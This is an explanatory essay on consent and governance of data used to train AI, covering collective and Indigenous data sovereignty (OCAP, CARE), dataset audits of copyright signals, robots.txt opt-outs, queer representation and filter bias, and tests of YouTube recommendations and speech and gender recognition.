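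Kyi and colleagues imagine a start-up that wants to buy users' old pictures from several platforms to train an image generator. The assembly that considers the request includes people who never uploaded anything, since they may appear in other people's pictures, and it turns the start-up down. Because the outcome is also invented, the example illustrates the procedure but doesn't show what a real assembly would decide.

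The 75 percent threshold also does little to protect a small minority. An assembly of 40 that mirrored the archive's speakers would include two objectors. If the other 38 voted yes, support would be 95 percent, and the company would get the objectors' recordings too. Kyi and colleagues recommend separate assemblies for groups with particular reasons to worry. That would help if the fifty objectors all came from one village, but not if they shared only their objection.

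### Four answers to who should hold data

Consent determines whether a company may use a recording, but who holds the data determines whom the company has to ask, who gets the money and who can change the terms later. The main proposals are to treat data as individual property, to protect it with individual rights that nobody can sell, to hold it as a commons, or to place it under a people's sovereignty or guardianship.

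| Answer | Who may permit AI training | Who may exclude others | Who profits | Who may delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual property | Each speaker, until they sell | Each speaker, then the buyer | Speakers when they sell, the buyer afterwards | Whoever owns the recording |
| Individual rights | Each speaker, for their own recording | Each speaker, for their own recording | Mostly the company | Each speaker can demand it |
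| A commons | The members, under rules they make | The members | Whoever the rules name | The members or their trustee |
| Collective sovereignty | The people's own authorities | The people's own authorities | The people as a whole | The people's own authorities |

**Individual property** gives speakers something to bargain with. They often lack this now because the person who recorded them may hold the rights to the recording. Suppose the company offers 100 dollars each and everyone sells except the fifty. It then offers the fifty 1,000 dollars each, and the forty who need the money most accept, leaving ten objectors. The company has paid 135,000 dollars for 990 recordings, and the law treats all the sellers as willing, even though forty of them refused until the company raised its offer.

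Speakers could license their recordings for a single use instead of selling them, but few individuals can pay a lawyer to draft the licence or enforce it. Ricaurte objects that payment accepts that everything is for sale, and this objection applies to licences too. Pistilli and Trevelin mention marketplaces such as Ocean Protocol, which track how buyers use data, but find that no such system has yet worked for the enormous datasets behind general-purpose models, where it is nearly impossible to isolate one person's contribution.

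**Individual rights** work more like a vote, which a citizen can use but not sell. All fifty people can keep their recordings out, and none of them can permanently sell the company their right to refuse. They can also change their minds. European data protection works roughly this way, although the GDPR lets companies process some data without consent. However, the company keeps nearly all the profit, and the fifty still have no say over the other 950 recordings.

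In *Tactics of Earthy Data*, the legal scholar diane U+16DE makes a deeper objection to this model. She argues that data governance assumes a contest between the individual and the economy, with data as a neutral thing that passes between them. She connects this to a "settler" habit of treating land as property or a resource, and argues that relations with land help to make data what they are. Her argument is very abstract, but it has consequences for consent in practice. If one of the archive's speakers describes the way to a burial place, she probably cannot waive the obligations attached to that place on her own by ticking a box on a form.

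**A commons** is a resource that a defined community shares under its own rules. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gets all the benefit of adding an animal but bears only part of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later won a Nobel prize for work showing that many communities have looked after shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for centuries. Unlike Hardin's pasture, which was open to anybody, the resources she studied had defined members, rules and penalties.

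*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies this distinction to data. LAION-5B was closer to Hardin's pasture, because anyone could take it and the people in it had no vote. Copying a dataset does not use it up as grazing uses up grass, but Garrido-Merchán argues that someone has to check, document and host it, and that this labour is limited.

Common Voice, one of his best examples, fits his own definition badly. It is a speech dataset in many languages that relies on volunteers, who at least know what they are giving. But its organisers put the recordings in the public domain, so users may do almost anything with them. Ostrom's first principle requires a clear boundary around who may use the resource, which a public-domain dataset lacks.

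Two legal forms come closer. In a *data trust*, people hand control of their data to a trustee who has a legal duty to act in their interest, and they can move to another trust if they dislike the terms. The fifty could therefore take their recordings to a trust that refuses AI training. The members of a *data cooperative*, like those of a credit union, own it, vote on its rules and share its earnings. If the other 950 members voted to allow AI training, the fifty would lose, unless the members had agreed beforehand that anyone could withdraw a recording.

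### Indigenous data sovereignty, OCAP and CARE

*Indigenous data sovereignty* is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, lands and knowledge. In *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron trace it to a movement that began in the 1990s in English-speaking settler countries. They call Indigenous peoples "rights-holders, not stakeholders". As rights-holders, Indigenous peoples can refuse to let a company use their data, and are not just one of several parties whose interests it ought to consider.

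In their account, this sovereignty rests on obligation rather than private property. Someone who receives data should first ask "to whom am I obliged with this data?" and then decide what to do with it. Some Indigenous geneticists accordingly treat DNA as "on loan" to researchers, whereas a laboratory might prefer to call it a gift. The charter of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, includes *kaitiakitanga*, which means acting as a guardian to secure a sustainable future for everyone. A guardian has duties that an owner may not have, and cannot freely sell what they guard.

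Canadian First Nations developed the best-known standard, OCAP:

- *Ownership* means that a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns their personal information.
- *Control* means that it can direct every stage of research that affects it.
- *Access* means that it can obtain information about itself wherever that information is.
- *Possession* means physical control of the data, which makes it possible to enforce the rest.

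For the invented archive, ownership would mean the recordings belong to the people even if a visiting linguist made them. Possession would mean moving them from the linguist's university to a server the people control. The First Nations Information Governance Centre trademarked OCAP in 2015, partly because outside researchers were distorting its terms.

"Ownership" is an awkward word in a framework for people who mostly reject private property as the basis of their authority. It was probably useful because universities and courts understand it. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance approved in 2019, leave it out. CARE stands for *collective benefit*, *authority to control*, *responsibility* and *ethics*. The alliance wrote the principles to complement FAIR, an older scientific standard for making data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A researcher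 could follow FAIR by putting all 1,000 recordings online for anyone to download. Under CARE, she would first have to ask who has authority over them and how the speakers' community would benefit.

A community that has authority over its data but doesn't hold it can be left asking for it back. *IKTRACE* (2026) reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project forbids unauthorised data mining, but in one case its members had to demand that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data. Some communities try to prevent this with their own licences. Others encrypt their data, limit who can see it or destroy it after a set time.

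Carroll and colleagues are wary of a universal code for Indigenous data. Pueblos in New Mexico, for example, forbid taking and sharing photographs of ceremonies, while some other Indigenous peoples have no such rule. A company that applied one people's rule everywhere would still be deciding for the others.

### Who speaks for the fifty?

The people's authorities might agree to train the recogniser and include the fifty recordings. They might also refuse on behalf of the 950 speakers who did not object, some of whom may badly want a phone that understands their grandmother. Collective sovereignty determines who makes the final decision, but it does little for people who disagree with that decision. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the idea depends on Indigenous governments taking a broadly democratic approach to research, or at least not using their power to censor their own people.

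Sometimes there is no obvious authority to ask. Health researchers in Canada studying end-of-life care among urban Indigenous patients found OCAP hard to apply and developed a different standard with a regional care provider. When a dataset combines many people, it can be hard to identify one governing council responsible for all of them. Other peoples know who leads them but cannot enforce a refusal because the states they live in do not recognise them.

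Requiring two permissions would protect the fifty better. The company would need permission from the people's authorities to use the archive at all, and then from each speaker to use that speaker's recording. The authorities could then not volunteer speakers without their agreement, nor could an individual sell what belongs to the whole community. The company would have less data, and there would be no recogniser if the authorities refused. That could be a serious loss for a language with few speakers, though the community's members could at least argue about it with their own leaders.

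Two permissions would not solve every conflict within a community. Suppose five of the fifty talk about same-sex relationships in their recordings, and fear their relatives more than the AI company. OCAP's principle of access gives the community a claim to information about itself, so a strict reading could let those relatives hear the recordings. A community can restrict access within its own archive, but the speakers might have to explain to someone why they wanted the restriction. Here the queer and decolonial critiques do conflict, because an individual right to delete would serve these five speakers better than sovereignty would.

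Queer people in general have no council, treaty or membership list, and many would not want a list because of how governments have used them. Carroll and colleagues say that non-Indigenous movements could not adopt OCAP or CARE unchanged. A consent assembly would also be hard to form, because organisers cannot draw a random sample of queer people without first finding out who is queer. A voluntary trust looks more promising. Transgender speakers could pool recordings, let the trustee license them for testing whether a speech recogniser works for transgender voices, and forbid any attempt to detect transgender people. However, the trust would represent only those who joined, and a company could buy recordings from someone else.

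Disabled people also have no common government. In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) borrow from Indigenous movements to propose "relational sovereignty", meaning a disabled person's authority to decide when to depend on others and on whose terms. They state that they are not displacing Indigenous political claims. The idea is useful for designing a wheelchair or a reading app, but it gives authority to individuals, so it cannot determine who may license data about disabled people as a group.

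### When a state claims sovereignty

Governments also speak of *digital sovereignty*, by which they usually mean a state's power to control the data, networks and technology its country uses. This power can protect people from foreign companies, but it can also strengthen the state against minorities within its borders.

In the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 15* (2026), Ricaurte describes a conflict in Mexico between the state's sovereignty programme and Indigenous self-determination. The government talks often about technological sovereignty and is building a national supercomputer, Coatlicue, but it still relies on American technology. Indigenous peoples claim their own autonomy and, according to Ricaurte, often do not regard themselves as Mexican. She says the problem is very hard to solve.

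If the hypothetical archive were in Mexico, the government could declare it national heritage, move it to the supercomputer and forbid American companies to copy it. Officials could then call the data sovereign even if nobody had asked any of the speakers for their consent. Companies also use the language of sovereignty. Ricaurte has photographs from an Amazon conference where the company promoted its services as a route to technological sovereignty.

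In *An alternative planetary future?*, Lehuedé asks whether digital sovereignty changes the system or only who benefits from it. He compares the versions put forward by the Chinese state, the European Union and Latin American civil society with Mignolo's "decolonial option", an ideal of a world with many centres of power that is neither capitalist nor centred on human beings. The three versions partly match this ideal in international politics, but much less in economics and the environment. Lehuedé finds that the Chinese and European versions can worsen coloniality in some areas, and he considers the Latin American one promising but unfinished.

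A country could protect its citizens' data very well and still fall short of Mignolo's ideal because it has a market economy, so readers who don't share that ideal may not care that the country fails. Lehuedé's opening question is useful even without the ideal. When a government takes control of data from an American company, it changes who benefits, and people may well be better off, but the speakers in the archive gain nothing unless they can refuse the government too.

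*‘Rescuing Europe’ and ‘balancing powers’* criticises the European Union's version on more historical grounds. It connects the infrastructure behind that version to colonial resource-extraction projects that predate the Union, and argues that Global Gateway, the Union's programme of investment abroad, is reviving the connection. On this account, Europe could stop depending on American companies while treating poorer countries much as those companies do.

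Activists disagree about whether to keep the word "sovereignty". *Resisting and Claiming Digital Sovereignty* (Couture, Toupin and Mayoral Baños, 2024) discusses civil society and Indigenous groups that challenge the digital sovereignty of established states. The Manifest-No supports data sovereignty for tribal nations. Yet the *Afro Feminist Data Futures Manifesto* (2023), from the Ugandan feminist technology organisation Pollicy, contains the line "Data Sovereignty should be eliminated!" alongside a demand for full control over personal data. The two positions may be closer than they sound. An African feminist who has watched governments shut down the internet has good reason to see sovereignty as a threat, while a First Nation that has spent decades trying to recover its own records has good reason to see it as protection.

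Communities also need money to govern data. Ricaurte coordinates a feminist AI network that funds community projects in Latin America, using money from abroad because she can find none for this work in Mexico. Its October 2025 call drew 129 proposals, some of them from Indigenous peoples and collectives of trans sex workers, but the network could afford to support only seven.

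## What audits of datasets have found

Before a community can govern data about itself, someone has to find out where the data is and how developers got it. In a *dataset audit*, researchers count what a dataset contains or check the terms on which its makers obtained it. They can check every item in a small dataset, but with billions of items they have to take a random sample and extrapolate. For example, if they find watermarks on 106 of 955 randomly chosen images, they can be fairly confident that between 9 and 13 percent of the images in the whole dataset have watermarks.

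### Ways of saying no

Those watermark figures come from CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion links to captioned pictures. The academic project DataComp extracted the links from Common Crawl's archive, and many of the same pictures are in LAION-5B. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) searched CommonPool for signs that somebody had objected to copying or at least claimed rights over a picture. They lacked storage for the whole dataset, so they used subsets, mostly of pictures with English captions.

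| Sign of an objection | How often it appeared | Did the collectors act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice in the caption | 0.21% of pictures | No |
| Copyright notice visible in the picture | 0.08% of pictures | No |
| Copyright entry in the file's hidden metadata | 2.28% of pictures | No |
| Watermark | 9–13% of pictures | No |
| Website terms that forbid scraping | 60% of pictures from the 50 largest sources | No |
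| Robots.txt file that bars an AI crawler from the whole site | Of 1.1 million pictures with a readable file, 48% had one barring OpenAI's crawler and 28% one barring Common Crawl's | Partly: Common Crawl obeys rules for its own crawler |

The three copyright figures come from 47.7 million pictures. If the rest of CommonPool is similar, about 122 million pictures with English captions carry some kind of copyright claim. The claims hardly overlap. In a smaller subset, the three searches produced 123,843 hits on 123,096 different pictures, so a developer who read only the captions would have missed more than 90 percent of the pictures with a claim.

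Watermarks are common but hard for software to detect. Lee and colleagues tested four detection programs. The best one overall found 59 percent of the watermarked pictures, and about half of the pictures it flagged had no watermark. LAION publishes its own watermark score for each picture in LAION-5B. At the usual cut-off, this score identifies only 51 percent of watermarked pictures, so a developer who relied on it would still train on the rest. Two thirds of the pictures it flags have no watermark.

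The last row of the table involves robots.txt, a short text file in which a website's owner tells named crawlers which pages to avoid. Common Crawl reads this file before it archives a page. But CommonPool contains links rather than pictures, so every developer who uses it has to download the pictures again from the sites that store them. By default, the downloading program does not use the name of any AI crawler. If an owner barred OpenAI's and Common Crawl's crawlers after Common Crawl had archived her page, her rules will therefore not stop these developers from downloading pictures from her site.

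CommonPool makes it hard for developers to check a website's terms, because it records where each image file is stored but not the page on which it appeared. Nearly half of the pictures from the 50 largest sources were on servers that belong to hosting or content delivery companies. A developer looking for a family blog's terms on copying might therefore find only those of its host, such as Amazon.

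Some of these signs may not be refusals. A copyright notice identifies who owns a picture, but the owner might be happy to license it for AI training. A website's terms may protect the website more than its users. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out that YouTube forbids outsiders to crawl its videos even when the uploader has chosen a permissive licence, while its terms let Google use the videos for its own business. They also traced restrictions on the sources of text that developers use to refine language models. They found that non-commercial restrictions applied to 99.8 percent of this text, often because OpenAI protects itself from rivals by forbidding people to build competing models with its models' output.

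The study of CommonPool also leaves out the people critics worry about most, because Lee and colleagues treat whoever put a picture on a web page as its owner. If a mother posts a photograph of her sons without a copyright notice, neither she nor her sons have sent any of the signals in the table. The 122 million pictures are good evidence that the collectors did not look for objections, but the figure is a poor estimate of how many people object.

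Lee and colleagues want dataset makers to publish the address of each original page, and they favour an opt-in rule. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) supports opt-in on the practical ground that a rights holder cannot opt out every copy of a work. An illustrator can edit the robots.txt file on her own site, but not the one on a fan's blog that reposts her work.

### Refusal since 2023

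In August 2023 OpenAI told website owners how to block GPTBot, the crawler that collects its training data, and many soon did. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) studied 14,000 web domains behind three large text datasets, using archived copies of the sites' robots.txt files and terms of service. It measured text in *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens from sites that completely barred at least one AI organisation's crawler rose from about 1 percent to between 5 and 7 percent. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent. These terms restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4, one of the three datasets.

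The word "crisis" describes some developers' situation better than others'. A site that barred only OpenAI counted as fully restricted. Among the largest sources in C4, sites with 25.9 percent of the tokens barred OpenAI, while sites with 4.1 percent barred Meta. The restrictions also came too late to affect C4 itself, whose makers used pages that Common Crawl had archived in April 2019.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) report in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that 10.6 percent of the million most visited websites completely blocked GPTBot by September 2025, as did 25.2 percent of the top thousand. They also cite 2025 tests in which crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt, so blocking can work against a company that uses its own crawler and identifies it by name. Blocking also changes what data is left for others to train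 on, since about 55 percent of news outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with under 4 percent of those rated low.

The newest figures come from *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), which checked 3.4 million ordinary, rather than popular, websites in five European countries in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. Lawenda then compared the files containing the opt-outs with web companies' templates to find out who had written them. In the Czech Republic, 78 percent came from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops and preselects "disallow" for AI training. Without Shoptet, the Czech rate would have been 0.84 percent. Squarespace, which also hosts websites, leaves a similar setting off by default, and 0.19 percent of its sites use it.

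Lawenda calls this *delegated consent*, a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users. An AI developer could fairly say that most Czech shopkeepers never objected to anything, and a critic could fairly reply that Squarespace's customers never agreed to anything either. The study did not interview site owners, so it cannot show how many know about the setting. It does show that the choice between opt-in and opt-out probably matters more than anything the average owner does.

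Lawenda also found a flaw in how auditors count refusals. Many start from lists of sites in Common Crawl's archive, which leave out sites that block Common Crawl. In a random sample from the Slovak registry of web addresses, 4.30 percent of working sites opted out, compared with 2.94 percent of the Slovak sites on Common Crawl's list. The list misses about a third of the refusals. The study of CommonPool probably misses some too, since all of CommonPool's links came from Common Crawl.

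### Eighty-one queer speakers

People can also be missing from a dataset without having refused to be in it. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* audited six English-language speech datasets that developers use, or could use, to check whether speech recognisers work equally well for everyone. Casual Conversations v2 had the highest share of identifiably queer speakers, at 1.44 percent, or about 80 of roughly 5,567 people. A dataset of accents from Edinburgh had one among 122 speakers (0.82 percent). The other four had none, including Common Voice with its 94,911 speakers. Across all six datasets, about 81 of more than 101,000 speakers were identifiably queer.

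The Edinburgh dataset has only one queer speaker, so it cannot show whether a speech recogniser makes more errors for queer speakers in general. If a recogniser got 20 percent of that speaker's words wrong and an average of 15 percent wrong for everyone else, the difference could come from the speaker's gender, accent, microphone or background noise. Another ten hours of recordings would only provide more information about the same person. A general comparison requires knowing how much the error rate varies between queer speakers, which researchers can't measure with only one.

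A sample of 80 speakers is much better. If individual error rates typically differ from the average by about 10 percentage points (the standard deviation), the margin of error for a group's average is roughly twice 10 divided by the square root of the number of speakers. For 80 speakers that is about 2.2 points, small enough to detect a five-point gap. If the 80 were split evenly between transgender men, transgender women and non-binary people, the margin for each group would be nearly 4 points, and a researcher could easily miss the same gap. The audit describes queer representation in these datasets as too low for robust measurement, which seems slightly too pessimistic for Casual Conversations but right for the other five.

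The datasets that report no non-binary speakers do so for different reasons. L2-ARCTIC and English Dialects record only "male" or "female", so either could include non-binary speakers without anyone knowing. According to the audit, the makers of a third dataset, Fairspeech, had recordings of non-binary people but left them out because there were too few and the results might be skewed. That is a reasonable statistical concern, but the omission means that nobody can use Fairspeech to find out whether a speech recogniser fails these speakers.

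The zero for Common Voice is odd because an older version of the dataset included speakers who gave their gender as "other". In an earlier test with that version, every speech model did worse for these speakers, but there were only between 8 and 86 of them per language, so the result is tentative. The version in the audit offers "non-binary" and "transgender" instead, and the audit does not explain what happened to the people who had chosen "other". The change in the form may partly explain their absence.

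The audit also covers only gender identity, because speech datasets rarely record anything else about queerness. A lesbian who ticks "female" is not counted as queer. Other queer contributors may have chosen not to state their gender, understandably, given the visibility dilemma. Common Voice could contain thousands of queer voices, and a recogniser trained on it could have learned from all of them, but without labels nobody can test how well it recognises those speakers.

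All four researchers who conducted the audit list Meta's research laboratory as an affiliation, and Meta made two of the six datasets, Casual Conversations and Fairspeech. One of these has the highest queer share of the six and the other has none, so the results show no obvious favouritism. The researchers also note, correctly, that a dataset's makers may have had an ethics review without mentioning it, particularly at a large company, and this caveat helps Meta.

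Making an open speech dataset bigger is unlikely to bring in more queer speakers if they have reasons to stay away. Anyone with a microphone can contribute to Common Voice, which has 778 times as many speakers as the Edinburgh dataset but fewer who are identifiably queer. Queer researchers have recruited speakers by word of mouth for collections such as MAGES, but these collections are tiny.

### Queer words that filters remove

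Filters meant to remove offensive text from datasets can also remove inoffensive writing about queer people. Google's staff built the C4 dataset from Common Crawl and deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, which was originally compiled to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined the deletions and found that, of all the identities it checked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a sample of deleted pages, 22 percent of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 percent of those that mentioned "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Some deleted pages were about same-sex marriage.

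The same list removed 42 percent of the pages that a language model classified as African American English, and 6.2 percent of those classified as white-aligned English. The list ignores context, and it affected two very different groups, probably because it includes words that their members use about themselves without meaning any insult.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran the list and three other filters over English sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the list flagged 76.8 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. These figures don't measure how much of all writing about either group the list would remove. A list of slurs flagged 3.5 percent of transgender mentions and 5.7 percent of cisgender ones, so the disparity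 depends on the filter.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. This is weaker evidence against the filters than it seems, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, and two students cannot represent everyone the filters affect.

Quality filters may matter more than filters for offensive language. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found that the list of offensive words used to filter C4, a large text dataset, removed 4.2 percent of sentences that named Western women and 2.3 percent of those that named Western men. A quality filter, which keeps text that resembles a set of approved web pages, removed 33.1 percent of the sentences naming Western women and 44.6 percent of those naming Western men. The figures for minorities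 and people from formerly colonised countries were close to those for Westerners of the same gender. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a dataset of queer slang, also suggests that quality filters are the more likely reason such slang is scarce in Dolma, another large text dataset.

*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited CommonPool's pictures by testing a standard filter that scores how well each picture matches its caption. The filter excluded data relating to LGBTQ+ people at higher rates and was more likely to keep data from Western countries. Some groups that were already scarce in the dataset became scarcer. A developer who applies this filter to CommonPool can therefore discard data about people who never asked to be removed and still keep pictures whose owners objected.

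### Where datasets and their makers come from

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has produced the broadest figures on geography. Longpre and colleagues audited nearly 4,000 public text, speech and video datasets for the initiative and recorded where each dataset's makers had their headquarters. Organisations in North America and Europe accounted for 93 percent of the text, 61 percent of the hours of speech and 60 percent of the hours of video. African and South American organisations each accounted for less than 0.2 percent of all three.

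To measure change, the researchers used the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if every country produces the same amount and close to 1 if one country produces nearly everything. It was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video, and none of the three had improved significantly since 2013, although the number of countries with at least one dataset rose throughout that period. A few new datasets from Kenya or Peru add countries to the list but hardly change the proportions when American and European organisations are also producing more.

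Where an organisation is based is a poor guide to whose words are in its datasets. Asian organisations account for 39 percent of the speech hours, mostly because of a single collection of audio from YouTube. Conversely, the group's first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), found that when languages of the Global South do appear in datasets, the text almost always comes from North American or European creators and websites, though this is hard to measure precisely.

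*AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) compares the country each language dataset represents with the countries where its makers work. It uses 13,462 dataset records that AI models extracted from research papers. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, institutions abroad made most of the datasets without any partner in the country. Nigerian institutions helped make only about 8 of the 37 datasets that represent Nigeria, and Egyptian institutions about 6 of the 55 that represent Egypt. American institutions helped make about 60 percent of the datasets about the United States, and also made many about other countries.

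This closely resembles the pattern decolonial critics describe, in which outsiders produce the knowledge about a place. But Nwatu and colleagues warn that a researcher's workplace does not reveal their nationality or intent. A Nigerian linguist at an American university is counted as American when researchers are classified by workplace. Most of Nwatu and colleagues' own team worked at the University of Michigan, but it included contributors from Nigeria, Peru and Ethiopia.

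The map also has large gaps. For 74 percent of the records, the team could not tell which country the dataset represents, usually because its makers had not said. Makers often name only a language, but a dataset in Spanish might contain nothing from Bolivia. Thirty-nine countries had no clearly attributed dataset, though this may only mean that their datasets appeared outside the papers the team searched.

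### Motives, causes and closed datasets

These counts cannot show what anyone intended. The person who compiled C4's word list was trying to keep unwanted words out of a search box, and nothing in the deleted pages suggests that this person was hostile to lesbians. Learning about motives requires other evidence, such as the documents behind LAION's beauty score.

A colonial cause is even harder to establish. The figures in *AtlasNLP* do not clearly show that former colonies depend on foreigners for datasets more than other countries do, which is the pattern to expect if colonial history explained who makes the datasets about a country. Russian institutions helped to make only 14 percent of the datasets about Russia, a smaller share than Nigeria's, while the figure for India is 54 percent. Nwatu and colleagues found that countries with more universities appear in more datasets, with a correlation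 of 0.65, and that rich countries appear in far more than others. Colonial rule may partly explain why some countries have less money and fewer universities, but the audit does not measure this. A better test would compare former colonies with countries of similar wealth that were never colonised.

Auditors also cannot examine datasets that are not public. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers of recent models tended not to publish their filtering scripts or the results. They list Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3 among the models whose reports do not mention filtering training data for harmful content. Lee and colleagues argue that CommonPool gives some idea of what is in commercial image datasets, since OpenAI has also said that it collected pictures from the internet. This inference is reasonable for scraped pictures, but companies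 also buy data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found news sites, including Le Monde and the Wall Street Journal, that allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals and block its competitors'. A closed dataset could contain more material whose owners agreed to share it than CommonPool does, or much less. For now, outsiders can check and criticise only the choices of developers who publish their data, such as LAION and Jasper.

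## What tests of models and platforms have found

People who cannot see a company's training data can still test the systems built with it. For example, they can ask a chatbot to choose between two patients who differ only in whether they are transgender. Testers of speech software cannot vary a speaker's identity in this way, so they compare average results for different groups. This is weaker evidence because the groups may also differ in other ways.

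Colonialism or heteronormativity may explain a difference found in a test, but so may more ordinary causes, such as a shortage of data or the tastes of other users.

### Russian videos for Kyrgyz children

The most direct test of a decolonial claim is *Empire Amplifier*, an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, which was part of the Russian Empire and then of the Soviet Union until 1991. Nel Escher, Bakyt Yrysov and four colleagues at American and Kyrgyz universities designed it. The idea came from an earlier study of 15 Kyrgyz families in Bishkek, the capital, in which parents blamed YouTube for their children's preference for Russian. Researchers in that study saw children watching 74 videos, 70 of them in Russian.

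The team used "sock puppets", automated browsers that imitate users. Students in Bishkek labelled the languages in 10,741 videos by hand, and the team treated the Russian-language videos as colonial content. This definition is easy to apply but crude, since it would include a maths lesson taught in Russian by a Kyrgyz teacher. Such videos seem to be rare, however. The students also recorded the apparent ethnicity of people on screen, and saw ethnic Kyrgyz in only 2.7 percent of the Russian-language videos.

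YouTube's homepage recommended Russian and Kyrgyz videos about equally often to new users in Bishkek. The mix was similar in Kochkor, a village where hardly anyone speaks Russian as a first language. YouTube evidently did not adapt its recommendations to the village, but it did not clearly favour Russian either.

Search results were more lopsided. The team took 144 popular search terms, 59 associated with children and 85 with adults, and ran each in its original form, in Kyrgyz and in Russian. The odds of a Russian result were 1.51 times as high for children's terms as for adults' terms, while the odds of a Kyrgyz result were only 0.12 times as high. If half the results for adults' terms were in Kyrgyz, for example, about 11 percent of the results for children's terms would be.

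Searches for Kyrgyz words returned mostly Kyrgyz videos. But for 52 terms that look the same in Kyrgyz and Russian, such as "Minecraft" and "Harry Potter", the odds of a Russian result were 4.81 times those of a Kyrgyz one. Children probably search for such names more than adults do, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

In the last experiment, each puppet watched ten videos and then browsed for eight steps. Puppets that had watched Russian children's videos kept getting mostly Russian recommendations. Those that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos got mainly Kyrgyz recommendations at first, but by the end English videos and wordless videos each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones. This result is discouraging for Kyrgyz parents, but it fits poorly with the idea that YouTube amplifies Russia's empire in particular. The puppets browsed at random, and a child who kept choosing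 Kyrgyz videos might have been recommended more of them.

Just two channels offer over 1,300 hours of children's videos in Kyrgyz, so a lack of supply is not the whole explanation. The audit also argues that if supply were decisive, English would dominate, since it is the most common upload language. That rules out only the simplest version of the supply explanation. YouTube may rank videos by how many people in the region watch them, and Russian children's videos have a huge audience across the former Soviet Union. The audit mentions popularity as a possible mechanism but does not test it. A fairer comparison would match Russian and Kyrgyz videos that hold viewers' attention equally well.

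Even if popularity is the cause, colonial history still matters. Russian is popular in Kyrgyzstan partly because Soviet schools required it and careers depended on it. The audit therefore gives some support to the claim that platforms pass on inequalities that empires left behind, but it does not show that they generally favour a former coloniser's language. When the team repeated the audit in Algeria, YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran, not videos in French. The team reasonably says it cannot interpret this without knowing more about local concerns, although mostly French recommendations would probably have seemed to confirm a bias towards the coloniser's language.

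The evidence of harm is also incomplete, because the audit measured recommendations and not how children speak. Children in the earlier study quoted Russian videos, but some of their parents also spoke to them largely in Russian. The audit also found an easy remedy for worried parents in sharing a device with their children. A puppet that imitated a child using the device of an adult who watched Kyrgyz videos got more Kyrgyz recommendations, even when the "child" watched Russian videos.

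### Guessing gender from a face

The clearest support for queer critics' objection to fixed categories comes from older tests of automated gender recognition. In 2019, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder used 2,450 Instagram photographs of people who had stated their gender in hashtags to test commercial gender-recognition programs. The programs were right about roughly 98 percent of cisgender people, meaning those who are not transgender. They classified up to 38 percent of transgender men as women, and all of them misclassified every nonbinary person.

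More data could have reduced the errors for transgender men, but not those for nonbinary people, because the programs were designed to answer only "male" or "female". Google stopped labelling people in photographs as "man" or "woman" in 2020, saying that appearance does not reveal gender, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classifier. The practice continues elsewhere, for example in Jasper's gender labels.

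### Speech recognition and the "other" box

Speech recognisers can work better for some people than for others, even though they do not need to classify anyone. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T on Common Voice 16.0, the older version with "other" as a gender option. The table shows how much higher each model's error rate was for speakers who chose "other" than for men, as a percentage of the men's rate.

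| Language | Speakers labelled "other" | Whisper | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 8 | +5% | +53% |
| German | 17 | +37% | +17% |
| English | 33 | 0% | +39% |
| Spanish | 42 | −2% | +11% |
| French | 19 | +5% | −0.5% |

If Whisper gets 10 percent of German men's words wrong, a 37 percent gap means it gets nearly 14 percent of "other" speakers' words wrong.

These results are more mixed than the summary in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* suggests. The models did worse for "other" speakers in seven of the ten comparisons, and the differences in the remaining three were close to zero. The summary's figure of 8 to 86 speakers per language counts recordings, which came from 8 to 42 people. A typical recording lasts about six seconds, so even the Spanish result rests on roughly nine minutes of speech. Attanasio and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory. Their significance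 test resamples the same few people 1,000 times, so it provides little evidence of how well the models would work for anyone else.

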